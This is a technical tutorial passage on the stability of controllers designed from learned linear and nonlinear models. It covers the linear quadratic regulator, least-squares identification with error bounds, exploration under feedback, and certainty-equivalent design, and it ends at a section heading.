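# Stability of Controllers Designed from Learned Models

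## Feedback, stability and the Riccati equation

Feedback control steers a machine or process by repeatedly measuring its condition and adjusting its inputs. Thermostats and the balancing software of legged robots work this way. Engineers usually compute the adjusting rule on a mathematical model, because trial and error on hardware is slow and damages equipment. Where physics alone does not supply a good enough model, they estimate one from recorded data. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that a model identified from finite data inevitably has some error. The rule therefore runs on a system slightly different from the one it was computed for.

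The difference between the model and the real machine often reduces performance only slightly. Sometimes, though, a controller that brings the model back to rest pushes the real machine further from rest at every step. *Kernel Methods for Linear Discrete-Time Equations* (2015) contains a case where a controller that stabilises the estimated system fails to stabilise the true one. In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) also report experiments in which simple designs that ignore the model's uncertainty fail to stabilise the true system.

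A controller that works in simulation can also fail on hardware. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained two neural-network controllers to balance a pendulum on a motor-driven cart. One trained in simulation on detailed equations for their laboratory rig, the other on a linear simplification that neglects viscous damping and rotational kinetic energy. (Both models were derived from mechanics rather than learned from data, but a given model error affects the controller in the same way whatever its source.) Both controllers learned to balance their own simulated pendulum for about 20 seconds. The one trained on the linear model also balanced the detailed model in simulation, along nearly the same trajectory, though the cart went past its 0.2-metre limit. On the physical rig that controller failed, while the one trained on the detailed equations handled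 disturbances and the small mismatch between rig and model.

### Plant, policy and closed loop

The plant is the real system to be controlled, as opposed to any model of it. Its state $x(t)$ is a list of $n$ numbers that summarises everything about the past that matters for the future. For the cart and pendulum these are the cart's position and velocity and the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The input $u(t)$ is a list of $m$ numbers that the controller chooses, here just the motor voltage. A linear plant in discrete time obeys

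$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t) + w(t).$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves when the input is zero, and $B$ describes how the input affects the state. The term $w(t)$ is process noise, a random disturbance that we assume is independent across steps, with mean zero and covariance $\sigma^2 I$. An equation of this form is called a state-space model. Few real plants are exactly linear, and for nonlinear plants $A$ and $B$ describe only small movements around an equilibrium.

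A policy, or controller, is the rule that turns measurements into inputs. The simplest useful one is linear, $u(t) = Kx(t)$, with a constant matrix $K$, the gain. (Many texts write $u = -Kx$, which flips the sign of every gain below.) Substituting the policy into the plant gives

$$x(t+1) = (A + BK)\,x(t) + w(t).$$

The plant running under its policy is called the closed loop. The engineer cannot change $A$ or $B$ but can choose the gain $K$, which changes the matrix $L = A + BK$ that governs the motion. With a learned model, the engineer can compute only $\hat A + \hat B K$, which differs from $L$ because $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ are estimates.

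### Two tests for stability

Without noise, $x(t) = L^t x(0)$. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the state by $\lambda$, so the state decays to zero from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of $L$ lie strictly inside the unit circle. In other words, the closed loop is stable exactly when the spectral radius $\rho(L)$, the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues, is less than 1. With one state and one input, this condition is $|a + bK| < 1$.

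The spectral radius is a statement about the long run, and this catches people out. Take

$$L = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the loop is stable. But from the starting state $(0, 1)$, the first component grows to 10 after one step and 38.7 after nine before it starts to fall. For any stable $L$ and any $\gamma$ between $\rho(L)$ and 1, there is a constant $\tau$ with $\|L^t\| \le \tau\gamma^t$, but $\tau$ can be large. A pendulum in a stable loop can therefore still tip over before the state decays.

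The other test uses a Lyapunov function, a scalar function $V(x)$ that behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the equilibrium, grows with distance from it, and falls at every step of the closed loop. Schoellig and colleagues give the exact conditions: two continuous, strictly increasing functions of the distance, both zero at zero and unbounded, must bound $V$ from below and above, and a third must bound the drop in $V$ per step from below. If such a $V$ exists near the equilibrium, nearby states converge to the equilibrium.

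For a linear closed loop there is a recipe. Pick any positive definite matrix $M$, meaning that $x^\top M x > 0$ for every nonzero $x$, and solve the Lyapunov equation

$$P = M + L^\top P L, \qquad\text{with solution}\qquad P = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (L^\top)^j M L^j.$$

The sum converges exactly when $\rho(L) < 1$. The function $V(x) = x^\top P x$ then decreases by $x^\top M x$ at each step. In the two-by-two example, ordinary distance from the origin is not a Lyapunov function because it rises at first. $V$ decreases from the first step because $P$ puts a heavy weight on the second component, which drives the rise in ordinary distance.

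For linear systems, the eigenvalue and Lyapunov tests always agree, and computing eigenvalues is easier. Lyapunov functions are useful because they also apply to nonlinear plants and to systems with noise.

### Stability when the noise never stops

Because noise is present at every step, no controller can make the state settle at the equilibrium. The sensible requirement is that the state's expected squared distance from the equilibrium stays bounded. Schoellig and colleagues call a closed loop with this property mean-square bounded.

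The covariance $\Sigma(t)$ of the state follows a simple recursion, $\Sigma(t+1) = L\,\Sigma(t)L^\top + \sigma^2 I$: the loop transforms yesterday's spread and the noise adds fresh spread. If $\rho(L) < 1$, the recursion converges to

$$\Sigma = \sigma^2 \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} L^j (L^j)^\top .$$

In the scalar case, with closed-loop coefficient $c$, the state's variance converges to $\sigma^2/(1 - c^2)$ when $|c| < 1$. At $c = 0.909$ this is $5.76\,\sigma^2$, so the state's standard deviation is about 2.4 times that of the noise. At $c = 1.1$ the variance grows without bound. Starting from rest, the state's standard deviation after 100 steps is about 30,000 times that of the noise.

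Suppose each step costs $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$, where $Q$ is positive definite and penalises distance from the equilibrium, and $R$ penalises effort. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) includes a short proof that an unstable loop has infinite average cost. If $\rho(L) \ge 1$, every power $L^j$ has an eigenvalue of size at least 1, so its Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of its squared entries) is also at least 1. Starting from $x(1) = 0$, the state at time $t$ is a sum of all past noise terms, each multiplied by a power of $L$, so its expected squared length is at least $\sigma^2(t-1)$. Averaged over $T$ steps, this lower bound is $\sigma^2(T-1)/2$, which grows without limit as $T$ increases, and the average cost therefore does too.

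The average cost also has no finite limit when $\rho(L) = 1$. For example, a scalar loop with $c = 1$ is a random walk. Its variance grows linearly rather than exponentially, rising by $\sigma^2$ every step, but it still grows without bound.

For a stable loop the average cost comes straight out of the Lyapunov equation. Set $M = Q + K^\top R K$, the cost per step written in terms of the state alone, and let $P_K$ be the solution. The expected change in $x^\top P_K x$ over a step is minus the stage cost plus $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(P_K)$, where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Over a long run the changes in $x^\top P_K x$ average out to nothing. What remains is

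$$J(K) = \sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(P_K).$$

So finite cost and stability coincide, at least when $Q$ is positive definite and every step counts equally. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, defines a stable policy as one whose total cost is finite from every starting state, which lets him treat general state spaces. He warns that the definition may lose its meaning when the cost discounts the future, as reinforcement learning objectives commonly do. For example, suppose the state grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, the cost of each step is $x^2$, and the discount factor is 0.8 per step. The terms of the sum then shrink by a factor of $0.8 \times 1.21 = 0.968$ per step, so the total cost from $x(0) = 1$ is 31.25, even though the state grows without bound.

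### The linear quadratic regulator

Usually many gains stabilise a plant. The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, is the policy that minimises the long-run average of the cost above:

$$J(K) = \limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_T]}{T},$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$.

To find it, suppose that the best achievable future cost from state $x$, leaving the noise aside, has the form $x^\top P x$. Then the best input now minimises

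$$u^\top R u + (Ax + Bu)^\top P (Ax + Bu),$$

the effort spent today plus the future cost of wherever the plant lands. Setting the gradient to zero gives $u = Kx$ with

$$K = -(R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A.$$

Putting this input back in has to reproduce the $x^\top P x$ that the argument started from. That requirement is the discrete algebraic Riccati equation:

$$P = Q + A^\top\left(P - P B\,S^{-1} B^\top P\right)A, \qquad\text{where}\qquad S = R + B^\top P B.$$

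This additive noise raises the cost by $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(P)$ per step, but the formula for $K$ does not depend on it, so the optimal gain is the same at every noise level.

The Riccati equation is essentially quadratic and can have several solutions. Engineers want the stabilising solution, the $P$ whose gain $K$ gives $\rho(A + BK) < 1$. One way to compute it is to start from a positive definite $P$, evaluate the right-hand side, and repeat with the result until the matrix stops changing. This is the same calculation as working backwards from a final time and letting that time go to infinity. When $Q$ is positive definite, the resulting $P$ also gives a Lyapunov function for the closed loop, which proves stability only for the $A$ and $B$ used in the equation.

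This requires two conditions. First, the pair $(A, B)$ must be stabilisable, meaning that some gain $K$ gives $\rho(A + BK) < 1$. The input must be able to stabilise any part of the state that would otherwise grow, but it need not influence the rest. Bertsekas (2017), in *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*, gives a simple example where this condition fails: $A = 2$, $B = 0$, $Q = R = 1$. The state doubles at each step and the input has no effect on it. The Riccati equation becomes $P = 4P + 1$, whose only solution, $-1/3$, cannot give the optimal cost because the cost is never negative.

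The cost must also penalise every direction in which the state grows by itself. This condition is called detectability, and a positive definite $Q$ guarantees it. Without it, the lowest-cost policy may well leave a growing direction uncontrolled. This is a practical hazard when the cost itself is learned. *Closing the Loop on the Poppy Humanoid* (2026) describes an LQR controller for a walking robot with a fitted cost function. With one tuning parameter at zero, the controller was unstable by the eigenvalue test on $A + BK$. The paper explains that LQR need not suppress deviations that the cost leaves out. Negative values of the parameter could restore stability, and the researchers ran the version at −2 on the hardware.

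### A plant with one number in it

All of this fits in a plant with one state and one input:

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t), \qquad a > 1.$$

Left alone, the state grows by a factor of $a$ per step. Let the cost per step be $q x^2 + u^2$. The Riccati equation shrinks to

$$P = q + \frac{a^2 P}{1 + P},$$

with gain $K = -aP/(1+P)$ and closed loop $a + K = a/(1+P)$.

The interesting case is a state cost near zero, where the designer cares almost only about saving effort. At $q = 0$ exactly, the equation has two solutions, $P = 0$ and $P = a^2 - 1$. The zero solution corresponds to doing nothing, which is free and therefore optimal, and which lets the state diverge. But for any positive $q$, however tiny, doing nothing costs an infinite amount, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero the stabilising solution tends to $a^2 - 1$. Hence

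$$K = -\frac{a^2 - 1}{a}, \qquad a + K = \frac1a .$$

Bertsekas (2017) identifies this as the optimal policy among the stable linear ones. It turns a growth factor of $a$ into a decay factor of $1/a$.

For $a = 1.1$, we get $P = 0.21$, $K = -0.191$ and a closed loop of 0.909. Even at $q = 0$, the update method converges to this $P$ from any positive start, though it stays at zero if it starts there. Starting from $P = 1$, it produces 0.605, 0.456, 0.379 and so on down to 0.21.

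Heavier penalties on the state give more forceful gains. For $a = 1.1$:

| State cost $q$ | Input cost | $P$ | Gain $K$ | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 0.210 | −0.191 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.259 | −0.226 | 0.874 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.774 | −0.703 | 0.397 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | −1.100 | 0 |

The bottom row is minimum variance control, where the objective puts no penalty on control effort. The policy cancels the whole state at every step, leaving only the latest noise. Every row is stable and optimal for its own objective, but some are much closer to instability than others. Any gain between −2.1 and −0.1 stabilises this plant, which has $a = 1.1$, and the low-effort gain of −0.191 is close to the upper edge of that range. If the true $a$ is 1.2, the same gain gives a closed-loop coefficient of 1.009, and the state diverges.

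### Designs that skip the model

Schoellig and colleagues use the term "indirect data-driven control" for fitting $A$ and $B$ to data and then solving a Riccati equation. Direct data-driven control computes the policy from the recorded states and inputs without an explicit model. For LQR, at least, leaving out the model does not seem to avoid the effects of its errors. Zhang, Wang and Jungers (2026), in *On Tikhonov Regularization for Direct and Indirect Data-Driven LQR Control*, write the gain in terms of covariances of the recorded data and solve a single optimisation problem in which $A$ and $B$ never appear. They prove that this gives the same gain as fitting $A$ and $B$ by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) and solving the LQR problem as if the fit were exact. If noisy data lead to a destabilising gain by one method, they therefore do so by the other.

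## Collecting data and bounding the model's error

The Riccati equation takes $A$ and $B$ as given. In practice an engineer estimates them by driving the plant with a varied input, recording the states and fitting the two matrices to the record. The fit needs an error estimate because small errors in the matrices can make the closed loop unstable. Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2017), in *Finite Time Identification in Unstable Linear Systems*, simulated a plant with three states and two inputs. The gain computed from the exact $A$ and $B$ gives a closed loop with spectral radius 0.22. The loop could become unstable when they computed the gain from matrices with random errors of about 5% of the matrices' overall size, or with an error of 3% of that size in a single entry.

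### The least-squares estimate

Suppose the engineer can measure the whole state. Stack the state and input at each step into one list $z(t) = (x(t), u(t))$ of $n+m$ numbers, and put the unknown matrices side by side as $\Theta = [A \;\; B]$. Each step of the record then supplies one equation, $x(t+1) = \Theta z(t) + w(t)$. Least squares chooses the $\hat\Theta$ that minimises the sum of squared prediction errors $\|x(t+1) - \hat\Theta z(t)\|^2$. Setting the gradient to zero gives

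$$\hat\Theta = \Big(\sum_t x(t+1)\,z(t)^\top\Big)\,G^{-1}, \qquad G = \sum_t z(t)\,z(t)^\top .$$

The first $n$ columns of $\hat\Theta$ are $\hat A$ and the rest are $\hat B$. Substituting the true equation for $x(t+1)$ gives the error:

$$\hat\Theta - \Theta = \Big(\sum_t w(t)\,z(t)^\top\Big)\,G^{-1}.$$

So the error is a noise term divided, in the matrix sense, by the amount of movement in the data.

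Suppose the one-state plant from the previous section, with $a = 1.1$ and $b = 1$, starts at rest. If the inputs are $1, -1, 1, 1$ and the noise is $0.1, -0.1, 0.1, -0.1$, the states are 1.1, 0.11, 1.221 and 2.243, and least squares gives $\hat a = 1.014$ and $\hat b = 1.055$. The low-effort gain for this model is only $-0.026$, and with that gain the real plant still grows by 7.4% per step, even though the estimates look decent for four steps of data.

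### Excitation

The matrix $G$ measures how far the data moved in each direction of the combined state and input space, which control engineers call excitation. If $G$ has eigenvalue $g$ along some direction, the standard error of the coefficients along that direction is roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{g}$. If a robot's ankle barely moves during the recording, the data contain almost no information about how the ankle's angle affects the next state, and the corresponding column of $\hat A$ is mostly noise. Logs from routine operation often have this problem because a plant near its set point hardly moves in any direction.

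Random inputs excite all the input directions equally, but the states receive only what the dynamics pass on. If a plant starts at rest and receives independent random inputs of variance $\sigma_u^2$ for $T$ steps, its state has covariance

$$\Sigma_T = \sigma_u^2\sum_{j=0}^{T-1} A^j B B^\top (A^j)^\top + \sigma^2 \sum_{j=0}^{T-1} A^j (A^j)^\top .$$

The first sum is the controllability Gramian, which measures how strongly the inputs can push the state in each direction. The second is the contribution of the process noise, which makes control harder but helps estimation. The smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_T$, written $\lambda_{\min}$ below, corresponds to the direction that is hardest to excite.

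Both sums are larger when $A$ amplifies. Dean and colleagues point out that heavily damped plants are therefore easy to control but hard to estimate, while the reverse is true of unstable plants.

### A bound for a finite number of experiments

Classical theory describes the error as the amount of data goes to infinity. An engineer with 50 recordings wants a bound for 50 recordings. Successive states in one recording depend on each other and on past noise, which makes the error formula hard to analyse. Dean and colleagues avoid this by running $N$ separate experiments from rest, each $T$ steps long with Gaussian inputs and noise, and fitting only the last transition of each. The $N$ data points are then independent. If $N \ge 8(n+m) + 16\log(4/\delta)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

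$$\|\hat A - A\| \le \frac{16\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\sqrt{\frac{(n+2m)\log(36/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad \|\hat B - B\| \le \frac{16\,\sigma}{\sigma_u}\sqrt{\frac{(n+2m)\log(36/\delta)}{N}} .$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector.

The error shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ because the noise term in the error formula, a sum of $N$ random products with mean zero, grows like $\sqrt N$, while $G$ grows like $N$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many experiments. Each row of $\Theta$ has $n+m$ unknowns and each experiment supplies one equation per row, so the error scales as $\sqrt{(n+m)/N}$ up to constants. For $A$, those constants depend on the noise level and on how strongly the least excited state direction is excited. For $B$, they depend only on the ratio of noise to input, because the engineer excites the inputs directly.

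The constants in the bound are loose. The main test plant in the paper has three states, three inputs, $B = I$, and unit variance for both noise and input. With 1,000 experiments and 95% confidence, the formula bounds the error in $\hat B$ by 3.9, while the typical error is closer to 0.1 and $B$ has norm 1.

Dean and colleagues also prove a version that uses the recorded data instead of $\lambda_{\min}$, which nobody knows without knowing $A$ and $B$. With $\Delta = \hat\Theta - \Theta$ and independent samples,

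$$\Delta^\top \Delta \preceq \sigma^2\left(\sqrt{n+m} + \sqrt{n} + \sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\right)^2 G^{-1},$$

where $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. In the same example this gives roughly 0.2 for $\hat B$, which is usable. It also describes an ellipsoid of plausible plants, narrow in the well-excited directions and wide in the others, whereas a norm bound describes a ball as wide as the worst direction.

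### The bootstrap

Both bounds assume independent samples, so they throw away all but one transition per experiment. Fitting every transition works better in practice, and for that case Dean and colleagues estimate the error by simulation, with a method called the bootstrap:

1. Fit $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ to all the data.
2. Simulate a synthetic data set of the same size on the model $(\hat A, \hat B)$, with fresh random inputs and fresh noise of the same variances.
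3. Fit new matrices $\tilde A$ and $\tilde B$ to the synthetic data, and record $\|\hat A - \tilde A\|$ and $\|\hat B - \tilde B\|$.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the 95th percentile of each list as the error bound.

The simulation's "true" plant is known to be $(\hat A, \hat B)$, so the errors in step 3 can be computed exactly. The engineer hopes that a fit's error is about the same for the real plant as for the simulated one. If the noise variance is unknown, the engineer can estimate it from the residuals, which are the prediction errors left after the fit.

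They tested the bootstrap bounds on random plants, some with three states and spectral radius 0.9, others with six states and spectral radius 1.01. The bootstrap bounds were close to the true errors, while the theoretical bounds would have been orders of magnitude too large. They still recommend the theoretical bounds for critical systems, where an empirical check is not enough. Step 2 assumes i.i.d. noise and a linear plant, so the bootstrap cannot detect when either assumption fails. In particular, it misses the bias from fitting a linear model to a nonlinear plant, which a later section discusses.

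### Collecting data from an unstable plant

The experiments above each start from rest and run for six steps before the plant is reset, which also keeps an unstable plant within bounds. An aircraft in flight can't be reset this way. In one long recording, an unstable plant soon leaves the region where a linear model applies, or hits a physical limit. Werner and Peherstorfer (2022), in *Context-aware controller inference for stabilizing dynamical systems from scarce data*, note that data collected without a stabilising controller become uninformative for this reason.

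Least squares also has a numerical problem when a plant has both stable and unstable modes. Faradonbeh and colleagues show that the largest eigenvalue of $G$ then grows exponentially with time, while the smallest grows only linearly. The matrix to invert therefore becomes increasingly ill-conditioned, although in theory least squares still converges outside a pathological class of plants.

The usual remedy is to collect the data under a gain $K_0$ that already stabilises the plant, with exploration noise $\eta(t)$ added on purpose:

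$$u(t) = K_0 x(t) + \eta(t).$$

The exploration noise is essential. Without it the input is an exact linear function of the state, so $G$ is singular and the formula for $\hat\Theta$ breaks down. More data do not help. The record obeys $x(t+1) = (A + BK_0)x(t) + w(t)$, and for any matrix $D$ of the right size the pair

$$A' = A - DK_0, \qquad B' = B + D$$

has the same closed loop, since $A' + B'K_0 = A + BK_0$. Take $a = 1.1$, $b = 1$ and the gain $-0.703$, which give a closed-loop coefficient of 0.397. A plant with $a = 1.803$ and $b = 2$ produces identical data under that gain. Under the low-effort gain of $-0.191$, however, the first plant is stable and the second grows by 42% per step.

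The scalar case shows how the amount of exploration noise affects the model's error. The plant is $x(t+1) = c\,x(t) + b\,\eta(t) + w(t)$, with $c = a + bK_0$. The state and the exploration noise at each step are independent, so $c$ and $b$ can be estimated separately from the data. After $T$ steps the standard error of $\hat b$ is $\sigma/(\sigma_\eta\sqrt T)$, where $\sigma$ and $\sigma_\eta$ are the standard deviations of the process noise and the exploration noise. If the exploration noise is a tenth the size of the process noise, this error is 0.1 after 10,000 steps. The standard error of $\hat c$ is only 0.009, because the process noise excites the state even without exploration.

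If the engineer then switches to another gain $K$, the error in the predicted closed loop is

$$(\hat c - c) + (K - K_0)(\hat b - b).$$

Data taken under $K_0$ therefore predict the loop well for gains near $K_0$ and less well further away, at a rate that depends on the exploration noise. Ten times more exploration noise gives the same accuracy in $\hat b$ with a hundredth of the data, but it shakes the plant harder. (Methods that shrink the noise while the controller runs come later.)

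Faradonbeh and colleagues suggest another way to separate $A$ from $B$, which is to run the plant under several randomly drawn gains. Data from two gains give $A + BK_1$ and $A + BK_2$, and the difference $B(K_1 - K_2)$ generally determines $B$ when there are no more inputs than states. However, a randomly drawn gain may not stabilise the plant.

Feedback can also bias ordinary least squares when the controller sees noisy outputs instead of the exact state, because the input then depends on past noise that can also appear in the regression's error term. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) removes this bias by using the injected excitation as an instrument, a signal that is correlated with the input but independent of the noise. With one input and one coefficient, the estimate is the covariance of excitation and output divided by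 the covariance of excitation and input, and the noise averages out of both.

### Finding a first stabilising gain

All this assumes that a $K_0$ already exists. An older controller or a rough hand-tuned one will often do. If there is none, the engineer has to find one while the plant is diverging.

Treven, Curi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stabilizing Controllers for Unstable Linear Quadratic Regulators from a Single Trajectory*, give a procedure for a plant that nobody can reset. At each step the algorithm applies a random input and observes the next state. It updates a ridge-regression estimate of $A$ and $B$ and draws an ellipsoid around it that should contain the true plant with a chosen probability. Then it searches, by convex optimisation, for a single gain that stabilises every plant in the ellipsoid. If no such gain turns up, it applies another random input. The first gain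 it finds ends the search. (How to compute such a gain is the subject of a later section.)

They tested it on the three-state plant of Dean and colleagues, whose fastest mode grows by about 2.4% per step. With purely random inputs, the median run took 44 steps. Replacing the ellipsoid with a ball raised this to 84, so the shape of the error set matters as well as its size. They also added feedback during the search, using the best gain for the current estimate even though it might be wrong. This cut the median to 25 steps and reduced the cost of the search, but the proof that the search always ends no longer applies. If the search does end, the guarantee on the final gain still holds.

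The number of steps matters because deviations in the state grow while the data are being collected. Over 44 steps, growth of 2.4% per step multiplies a deviation by less than 3, while growth of 50% per step would multiply it by more than 50 million. Faster growth also produces a stronger signal. On a scalar plant with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 1.8$, the algorithm stopped after four steps.

The ellipsoid depends on a prior belief that the entries of $A$ and $B$ are near zero, and the user sets the strength of that belief with the ridge penalty $\lambda$. In the scalar example, with $\lambda = 3$ and unit noise, the prior standard deviation is 0.58, so the true values lie about three standard deviations from zero. The ellipsoid did not contain the true plant, but the algorithm still stopped after four steps. A gain computed from such an ellipsoid comes with no guarantee for the real plant. Treven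 and colleagues recommend $\lambda \approx 1/C^2$, where $C$ is an upper limit on the size of $[A \;\; B]$, but this requires knowing such a limit.

Stabilising a plant can take less data than identifying it. Werner and Peherstorfer use a definition from earlier work, in which data are informative for stabilisation if one gain stabilises every linear model consistent with them, even if those models differ in other ways. A controller need only stabilise the unstable modes. Let the columns of $W$ span the left eigenvectors of $A$ with unstable eigenvalues. Then $W^\top x$ follows its own small linear system. If a gain $\hat K$ stabilises that system, $K = \hat K W^\top$ stabilises the full plant and leaves its stable eigenvalues unchanged.

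Large plants need far fewer samples with this approach. In *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025), the number of samples scales roughly as $\ell^2 m + n$ for $\ell$ unstable modes, instead of $n^2 m$. With 1,000 states, two inputs and five unstable modes, that is about 1,000 samples instead of 2 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the methods in both papers need more than ordinary recordings. They find the unstable directions from the adjoint system, which in effect means running the dynamics with $A$ transposed. This is often possible in a simulator but generally not on a physical machine.

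### Plants that need exponentially more data

The bound of Dean and colleagues can depend strongly on the number of states $n$, even though $n$ appears explicitly only under a square root, because $\lambda_{\min}$ can also depend on $n$. For some plants, $\lambda_{\min}$ shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

Consider a chain in which the input moves the last state, each state weakly moves the one before it, and little noise enters in between. If every link passes on less than half the signal, almost nothing reaches the far end. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, prove that for a class of plants containing such chains, estimating $A$ to accuracy $\epsilon$ takes at least

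$$\frac{4^{\,n-3}}{3\epsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$$

samples in the worst case, for some accuracy and confidence level, whatever the algorithm. Each extra state multiplies the minimum by four, so going from 10 states to 20 multiplies it by about a million. Larger inputs are a way out in principle, but they would have to grow exponentially as well.

One might hope that the coefficients that are hard to learn are also irrelevant to control. Sometimes they are not. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, start from a plant with two states:

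$$x_1(t+1) = x_1(t) + \alpha\,x_2(t), \qquad x_2(t+1) = u(t),$$

plus noise. The only way to influence $x_1$ is through $x_2$. With the policy $u = k_1x_1 + k_2x_2$, a stable closed loop $L$ must satisfy $\det(I - L) > 0$, and here $\det(I - L) = -\alpha k_1$. So $k_1$ must have the opposite sign to $\alpha$, and an engineer who does not know the sign of $\alpha$ cannot choose a stabilising gain.

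They then put the unknown sign at the far end of a chain. If each link passes on half the signal and the input has unit power, their lower bound on the number of samples needed to find a stabilising gain with 95% confidence is about 240 for a chain of five states, 249,000 for ten, and 260 billion for twenty.

Both papers prove that the data requirement is at most exponential in the controllability index, the number of steps an input needs to reach every state, provided that the links are not arbitrarily weak. Extra actuators can therefore greatly reduce the data needed. In simulations of a chain with eigenvalue 0.5, Tsiamis and Pappas found that the data requirement appeared to grow exponentially when one input drove the end of the chain, and also when a second input entered halfway along. With an input at every other state, the growth became polynomial.

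These are worst cases, and they depend on noise that does not directly enter most of the states. If noise enters every state directly, identification takes only polynomially many samples. Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether stabilisation can still be exponentially hard under such noise. However, many machines resemble short chains. A motor torque changes a velocity, which changes a position, and disturbances often enter only at the motor.

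### Nonlinear plants under a perturbed policy

The recipe of a stabilising policy plus exploration noise carries over to many nonlinear plants. Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, study plants of the form

$$x(t+1) = \Theta\,\phi(x(t), u(t)) + w(t),$$

where $\phi$ is a known list of nonlinear functions, called features, and $\Theta$ is unknown. For a pendulum the features include the sine of the angle, and the unknown coefficients depend on the mass and length. Least squares works as before, with $\phi$ in place of $z$. The data come from one trajectory under $u(t) = \pi(x(t)) + \eta(t)$, where $\pi$ is a known policy that keeps the state bounded.

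Earlier work showed that random inputs can fail to identify nonlinear plants, and used inputs planned to gather information instead. Musavi and colleagues prove that random perturbations are enough if the features and the policy are real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents them near every point. Polynomials, sines and exponentials are real-analytic. For a trajectory of length $T$, the error then falls as $1/\sqrt T$, the same rate as for linear plants.

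If some combination of features, $v^\top\phi$, is zero throughout the data, least squares cannot determine the coefficients in the direction $v$. The proof rules this out by showing that the data excite every combination of features. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume, and noise with a continuous component moves the state and input off that set with positive probability at every step.

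In simulations of a pendulum and of a drone with 13 states and seven unknown parameters, the error fell at this rate. They also analysed set-membership estimation, which keeps every $\Theta$ whose prediction errors stay within a known noise bound. Its error falls faster, roughly as $1/T$, if the noise often comes close to that bound.

Smoothness of the plant does not guarantee that an experiment will reveal its unknown coefficients. In one of the paper's counterexamples, an unknown coefficient multiplies a function that is zero for states below 4 and rises smoothly above. The input lies between −2 and 2 and the noise between −1 and 1, so a state that starts at zero never exceeds 3, and the coefficient stays unknown however long the experiment runs. Analytic plants avoid this problem in theory, but a feature such as $x^9$ never exceeds a billionth while $|x| \le 0.1$, so estimating its coefficient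 from such data is impractical. The theorem accounts for this through constants that depend on the plant, but the paper gives no general formula for them.

*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses a neural network instead of known features but collects data in much the same way. It fits its model to trajectories recorded under a known stabilising controller, with an excitation signal drawn from a distribution the user designs.

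### Checks before computing a gain

- Excitation: scale the states and inputs to comparable units and compute the smallest eigenvalue $g$ of $G$. If $\sigma/\sqrt g$ is too large, look at the eigenvector to see which movement is missing, and change the input or add an actuator. A longer recording of the same kind helps only slowly.
- Residuals: predict a fresh recording one step ahead. The prediction errors should be about as large as in the fit and uncorrelated with earlier states and inputs. A visible pattern points to a nonlinearity, a delay or a missing state, and the error bounds above then no longer apply.
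- Error bound: run the bootstrap or compute the ellipsoid, and write down the confidence level and the assumed noise variance. Keep the ellipsoid if the design method accepts one, since Treven and colleagues needed about half as many steps with it as with a ball.
- Range: compare the smallest and largest value of every state and input in the data with the values expected under the new controller. Outside the recorded range the model is an extrapolation, and no error bound computed from the data covers it unless the plant really has the assumed form there.

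## Using the estimated model as if it were true

The simplest design substitutes the estimates $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ for $A$ and $B$ in the Riccati equation and applies the resulting gain $\hat K$ to the plant. Control engineers call this certainty-equivalent or nominal design because it treats the estimates as certain and ignores any error bound. If the Riccati equation has a stabilising solution, the gain stabilises the model. Whether it also stabilises the plant depends on the model error and on how much error the closed loop can tolerate.

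The one-state plant with $b = 1$ and a state cost near zero makes this easy to see. An estimate $\hat a > 1$ gives $\hat K = -(\hat a - 1/\hat a)$, so the plant runs with the closed-loop coefficient

$$a + \hat K = \frac{1}{\hat a} + (a - \hat a).$$

The first term is what the designer expects, and the second is the full model error. For the mismatch in the first section, with $\hat a = 1.1$ and a true $a$ of 1.2, the sum is $0.909 + 0.1 = 1.009$. The same gain stabilizes the system for any true $a$ between −0.809 and 1.191, so it tolerates a large overestimate of $a$ but only a small underestimate.

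The result is worse if we fix the plant at $a = 1.1$ and vary the estimate, because an underestimate also weakens the gain. An estimate of 1.05 gives a gain of −0.098 and a closed loop of 1.002. If the estimate falls below 1, the model is stable without control, so the low-effort gain is zero.

With a heavier state weight of $q = 1$ and the same plant, however, any estimate between about 0.2 and 2.4 leads to a stabilising gain. Whether the data are good enough can therefore depend on the objective.

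### From model error to closed loop

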